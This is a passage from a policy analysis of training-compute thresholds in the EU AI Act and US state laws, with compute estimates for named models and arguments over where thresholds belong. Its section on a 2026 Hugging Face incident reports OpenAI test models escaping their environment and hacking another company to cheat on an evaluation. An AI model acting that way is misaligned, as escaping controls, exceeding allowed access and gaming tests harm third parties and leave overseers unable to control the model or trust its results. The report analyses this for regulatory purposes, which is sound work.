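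The AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, but an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25 in the notification and no longer appears to exceed the threshold. The provider should keep the unrounded figure in its records.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence. The usual argument would be that the model does not match the most advanced models, a standard that rises as they improve. The European Commission asks for actual or predicted benchmark results and advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the number of training examples and the expected use of tools. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

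A provider cannot rely on safeguards in its argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and impose a fine.

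### Estimation under the state laws

None of the three state laws prescribes an estimation method or a margin of error. They also don't require a developer to keep a record of its calculation or report its training compute to the state. Each developer has to decide for itself whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations.

Planned compute matters in California and New York, where the definition of a frontier developer includes someone who "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A developer that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. Illinois omits these words but covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model.

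The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois cover a company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, but both laws let the state agency require other information. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules to implement the law. In Illinois, only large frontier developers have to commission audits, so the audits will not catch a developer that wrongly believes it is below 10^26.

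### Two clear cases

Estimates for Llama 3.1 405B range from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on how the estimator counts attention. Even a value 30 per cent below the lower figure, 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, would be clearly above the EU's threshold. The model's open weights do not exempt Meta from any duties, but Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model in 2024. The three state laws do not cover the model, whatever Meta's revenue, because even the higher estimate would have to more than double to reach 10^26 FLOP.

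Training AliceAI 80B took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one twenty-eighth of the 10^25 threshold. The estimate stays above 10^23 FLOP even with the lowest active parameter count consistent with the developers' rounded figure. If the provider offered the model in the EU, it would have the duties for general-purpose models but would not have to notify the Commission.

### A borderline case: DeepSeek-V4-Pro

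For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the classification depends on small items that an estimator could ignore for the other two models. The table gives low, central and high estimates in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training by 6ND | 9.28 | 9.70 | 9.95 |
| Multi-token prediction | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Context-dependent attention | 0 | 0.24 | 1.39 |
| Training the final model to imitate the specialists | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
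| Total | 9.6 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the provider must do | Keep monitoring compute | Notify within two weeks | Notify within two weeks |

The low and high estimates for pre-training allow for rounding in the published inputs, and the low one also subtracts an input embedding that the parameter count may include. All three estimates assume a multi-token prediction module like DeepSeek-V3's. The high estimate adds 14 per cent for attention, as in V3, but this is probably too much because V4 compresses its attention. The amounts of imitation training, half a trillion tokens in the central estimate and a trillion in the high one, are guesses.

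Outsiders can say only that the model is probably above the threshold, but DeepSeek can replace most of these assumptions with its own records. It is not allowed to choose the low estimate, because that estimate leaves out computation for attention and imitation training that DeepSeek knows took place. This applies even though the high estimate is only 25 per cent greater, which is within the permitted error.

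If a provider were still unsure before the run, it would be safer to notify. The European Commission says a notification may be necessary once a provider can foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The provider could also contest the presumption, and exceeding the threshold by only 4 per cent would help its case, but it would still need evidence that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. All three estimates are far below the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws, so those laws do not apply.

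### A fine-tuned model: Composer 2.5

If Cursor's reported 85 per cent share of Composer 2.5's training compute is measured in FLOP, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot AI used for the original model, whatever that amount was. This is far above the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider, which is one third of the original model's compute. A modifier reaches that threshold when its own training makes up 25 per cent of the total.

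If the share measures chip-hours or cost rather than compute, it would have to overstate Cursor's training compute 17-fold to put the true figure below the limit. A more serious doubt is whether generating answers during reinforcement learning counts under the Commission's narrower definition for models without systemic risk. If it doesn't, Cursor would be below the limit with updates at less than about 6 per cent of its compute, which is possible if it discarded nearly all the answers.

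As a provider, Cursor would also have to compare the whole model's training compute, including the compute used to train the reused weights, with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the total is about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, as estimated earlier, Cursor would have to notify the Commission. This conclusion is less certain, because the total would fall below 10^25 FLOP if Cursor's own training took less than 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40 per cent of the implied figure. California's threshold is five times the estimated total.

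Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than the one-third limit. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, so another company doing this work would not have become a provider. The European Commission expects few modifiers to reach the limit at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### How the thresholds can change

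The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission can also add benchmarks or other indicators to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The 10^23 threshold and the one-third rule appear only in the guidelines, so the Commission can change them by revising the guidelines. It already raised the lower threshold after its 2025 consultation because it decided that some of its original example models were not typical of those the Act should cover. Academic and non-profit groups had trained these models purely for research.

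The California Department of Technology must annually review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and it accepted public comments until June 2026. The department can only make recommendations, so changing either the 10^26 threshold or the revenue test requires new legislation.

The law requires the department to consider whether developers can find out before training if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first criterion because developers plan their compute in advance. It does worse on the last because outsiders' estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three.

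The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as this is consistent with the California act's purposes. If Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft, the department would have a strong reason to recommend lowering California's threshold tenfold. New York's AI office and Illinois's emergency management agency will also recommend changes to their states' laws in annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

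## How well compute thresholds select risky models

A compute threshold can select the wrong models for two reasons. First, the estimate of training compute may be wrong, which better records and clearer counting rules can fix. Second, even if the estimate is right, a model may be more or less dangerous than its compute suggests. Better counting can't fix this, because compute is only an easily measured proxy for the risk the law is meant to address.

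### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that compute is the best available metric for deciding which models a regulator should look at. They give several reasons:

- Models trained with more compute reach a lower loss and tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if people misuse them, and more people rely on them.
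- A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a model before there is anything to test.
- A developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold usually ends up with a weaker and less risky model.
- Cloud providers and other outsiders can check the figure without seeing the architecture or the data.
- Compute is proportional to cost, so the rules apply mainly to companies that can afford to comply.

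Heim and Koessler call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". They think a threshold should determine only which developers have to notify the regulator and evaluate their models, and that the evaluation results should then determine which safeguards are necessary. A law could require some precautions from the start, as long as developers can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

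Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also supports using compute thresholds as a filter. Without one, it argues, developers would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such risk. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford this.

Ansari points out that regulators still rely mostly on developers' own figures, which qualifies the claim that compute is hard to disguise. Transformer replies that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. That is a reasonable answer for a secret training run, but it doesn't cover a developer that interprets an unclear rule in its own favour, for example by not counting a teacher model's forward passes.

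### What compute predicts

The link between compute and danger has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker at each one. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs clearly go with lower loss. The correlation with average performance over many tasks is weaker, and they conclude that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for regulators because their biggest worries, such as help with making a pathogen, concern individual tasks.

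Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores were off by only about a factor of two on average, so compute seems a decent guide to general capability among models of similar age and efficiency.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. If so, nobody can justify setting a threshold at 10^25 rather than some other number, and Hooker notes that neither the EU nor the White House justified its choice. Hooker also points out that models trained with far less compute than either threshold cause harms, such as producing toxic text and leaking memorised personal data. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, similarly argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

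Transformer accepts that thresholds are the wrong tool for existing harms like these. They are meant to catch dangerous abilities that no model has yet, which will probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. Whether that assumption is still safe depends mostly on how fast training methods improve.

### Better algorithms and data

Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. On a public leaderboard, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

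These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws set their thresholds in FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM, trained on 366 billion tokens, used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than Llama 3 8B. Hooker is right that compute does not determine which model is better, but the examples make the mismatch between compute and quality look larger than it is.

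Hooker attributes much of the improvement to better data. Developers can remove duplicates and low-quality text, which lets them train on fewer tokens without losing performance. They can also improve a model after pre-training with little additional compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

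Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1.4 years |

At the fastest rate, the model would be below even the EU's 10^23 threshold after three years.

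Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that start-ups and universities have a particular incentive to find such savings because they have little compute. So do most Chinese companies, because US export controls limit how much compute they can buy. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, fits this argument.

Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and across the whole field, so regulators have time to adjust. Erben and colleagues add that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of spending less. The most capable models should therefore still be among those with the most training compute.

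This reply is good if the aim is to find the first model with a new dangerous ability, but much weaker if the aim is to find every model with that ability, because later developers can reach it with less compute. Erben and colleagues say that the EU has to decide which aim it wants to pursue.

Recent evidence also weakens the reply as a defence of the specific threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier, yet most of its models that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 would not require a transparency report for a leading Claude model below that threshold, even if Anthropic has other models above it.

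### Sparse and distilled models

A mixture-of-experts model usually outperforms a dense one with the same FLOP count, so it can fall below a threshold that an equally capable dense model exceeds, even when the counts are exact. The effect seems modest, though. The 1.69-fold reduction in compute that Moonshot AI measured from greater sparsity is smaller than one year of algorithmic progress at the slowest published rate.

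Distillation causes a bigger problem because a small student model can learn a good deal from a teacher trained with far more compute. Only testing can establish how much of the teacher's ability the student has acquired, whether or not the law counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

Erben and colleagues suggest using the relationship between compute and performance to find models that do unusually well for their declared compute, which the regulator would then investigate. This would flag many distilled models, along with models whose developers had found a better algorithm or under-reported their compute. The regulator would still have to work out which explanation applied to each model.

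### Compute spent during use

A finished model can often do more if it gets more compute for each task, and this extra compute doesn't change the training total. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, make many attempts, or split the work among many copies of itself.

Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters solves a hard problem in 5 per cent of attempts, and a program can check whether an answer is right. Each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^n.

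| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Compute, without attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP |
| 10 | 40% | 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP |
| 100 | 99.4% | 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP |

The model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, using a trivial amount of compute compared with the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP needed to train a model of this size. Real gains are smaller because attempts often fail for the same reason. Repeated attempts work well for hacking because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked.

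Transformer suggests that laws could count reinforcement learning or even inference compute. The EU and California already count reinforcement learning. Inference compute is much harder to include because it depends on what users do after release. Total inference compute across all users is also a poor measure of danger. If customers generated a trillion tokens a day with the model above, its inference compute would pass 10^25 FLOP in about four and a half months, even if the model were harmless.

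A regulator can instead use training compute to choose which models to test, then let each model use a large amount of compute during the tests. This can identify large models that become dangerous when they use more compute to answer, but it misses small models that do the same, because nobody would be required to test them.

### Keeping a threshold up to date

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Erben and colleagues think the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covers too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would review it twice a year or tie it to the largest training runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Hooker would also replace the fixed number with a threshold based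 on a percentile of the models released that year.

It is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues also give reasons to raise it: regulators can evaluate only a limited number of models, and society may learn to cope with abilities that were once dangerous.

The table compares three policies over three years, starting from 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient, the largest runs grow 4.6-fold, and computing speed per dollar grows 1.3-fold. The third column converts the threshold into the number of operations today's algorithms would need for the same result.

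| Policy | Threshold after three years | Equivalent in today's operations | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it to keep capability constant | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 | $0.3 million |
| Leave it fixed | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | $8 million |
| Raise it with the largest runs | 9.7 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^28 | $800 million |

A threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability would soon apply to runs that a small company or university department could afford. One that rises with the largest runs would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would exempt models far more capable than those that first worried legislators.

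Setting the threshold relative to the largest run also requires knowing how much compute that run used. The largest documented run is Grok 4, and a threshold at a tenth of its estimated compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If another company has secretly used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, the threshold should be ten times higher.

### Counting errors and proxy errors

| Source of error | Typical size | Would a perfect count fix it? |
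|---|---|---|
| Counting all parameters of a mixture-of-experts model | 18-fold for DeepSeek-V3 | Yes |
| Leaving out attention and multi-token prediction | 17% for DeepSeek-V3's main run | Yes |
| Estimating an undisclosed model from outside | 2- to 3-fold, sometimes more | Yes, if the developer disclosed its inputs |
| Three years of better algorithms | 6- to 150-fold | No |
| Post-training methods | 5- to 20-fold | No |
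| Compute spent during use | Depends on the user's budget | No |

Hooker also objected that the laws did not specify how to count FLOP, which left gaps for developers to exploit. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since filled many of these gaps for the EU, but the American state laws still do not specify a counting method.

Counting compute more precisely would do little to improve the selection of risky models. The Commission permits an error of 30 per cent, which equals about three months of progress if algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, even a threefold error in an outsider's estimate equals only one year of progress. Precision matters mainly for fairness and legal certainty, since a company needs to know whether it has to comply.

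Allowing exceptions to a compute threshold helps when compute is a poor proxy for risk. The EU's rules allow exceptions both above and below the threshold, but SB 53 does not. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may be needed then.

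### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). About 700 agents took part without human direction (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). OpenAI itself disclosed the incident.

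Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". Besides its compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the law restricts which incidents developers must report. That restriction is enough to explain the outcome, so the statement does not show that the models were below the compute threshold.

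| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
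| A model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Debatable |

Only the last row might apply. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, and the law associates autonomous cyberattacks with catastrophic risk. However, exploiting a security flaw is not necessarily deception, and the state evidently did not think the incident met the definition.

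Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25, or abolishing it, would therefore not have changed whether OpenAI had to report. The threshold might have been a second reason that it did not have to. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models, and the reporting duty covers only a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model still in training that has not yet passed that figure may not count, even though its developer is already a frontier developer.

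The proposals that followed also concern the definition of an incident. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposed wording does not require an injury. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, likewise says that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

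Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans in September, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's summary of the report (2026) lists these main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
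- Companies should have to report more kinds of safety incident and prepare to shut their models down. The state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

None of these alters the figure of 10^26. The first might make it less important, since standards for all AI companies would not depend on a model's compute. But the summary also calls for independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and the state would need a way to decide which models those are.

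Two days before the report came out, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the hack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the company's poor security practices. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business practices that has no compute threshold.

### Lowering the threshold

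The best argument for a lower threshold is that failing to cover a dangerous model could lead to deaths, while covering a harmless one means some unnecessary paperwork and testing for the developer. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold becomes more likely to miss dangerous models.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would lower the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP, and the strictest treaty proposal would go lower still.

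The argument is persuasive for cheap duties, such as notifying a regulator, but less so for expensive ones. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and evaluating its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, doubts that smaller competitors could absorb such costs as easily.

### Keeping it high

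Erben and colleagues want a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because regulators have limited staff. Kumar and Manning expect more than 100 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator that can examine 15 models properly would learn little from examining 200 superficially, and it might miss the risky one.

Transformer would also let the threshold rise slowly, provided tests of models at the current level find nothing dangerous. David Sacks has opposed a low threshold to protect smaller companies, and SB 53's findings state a similar aim of not burdening small companies behind the frontier.

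Transformer's condition matters, and the events of 2026 make it hard to meet. OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems. In August, OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a level at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. This is a poor time to raise a threshold on the grounds that models at the current level are safe. Limited staff is still a reason to raise it, but hiring more evaluators would also address that problem.

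### Replacing it

Critics of thresholds usually want to measure capability directly. Hooker proposes a risk index that combines several measures of performance, so that a mistake in one matters less. When Newsom vetoed the stricter bill in 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. Measuring capability directly is appealing because it would judge both an efficient small model and a wasteful large one by what they can do.

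Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests are a better guide to risk, but think they come too late and cost too much to serve as the first filter. The Hugging Face hack supports their point about timing, because it happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models. A law that imposed security duties only after a model had failed a test would not have required the test itself to be run somewhere secure. Planned training compute is known months before such tests.

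A law could instead cover companies above a certain size or level of spending, rather than individual models, as the revenue test in the three state laws already does in part. This would include models still in training, distilled models and compute used to run models, and nobody would have to argue about whether a model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train.

Revenue is a poor test on its own, however, because it would exempt a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, and would cover a large retailer that trained a small chatbot. Spending on AI development would work better, although a company could divide it among affiliates unless the law counted their spending together. Heim and Koessler also consider the number of users, which indicates how many people a failure would affect, but nobody knows that number before release.

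These options can be combined, and different duties need different triggers. Planned compute is the most practical trigger for notifying a regulator and securing the training and testing environment, because those duties have to start before anyone can test the model. Test results are better for deciding what safeguards the model needs for release. Incident reporting needs no compute threshold, because an incident such as a model breaking into another company's systems gives the regulator direct evidence of what the model can do.
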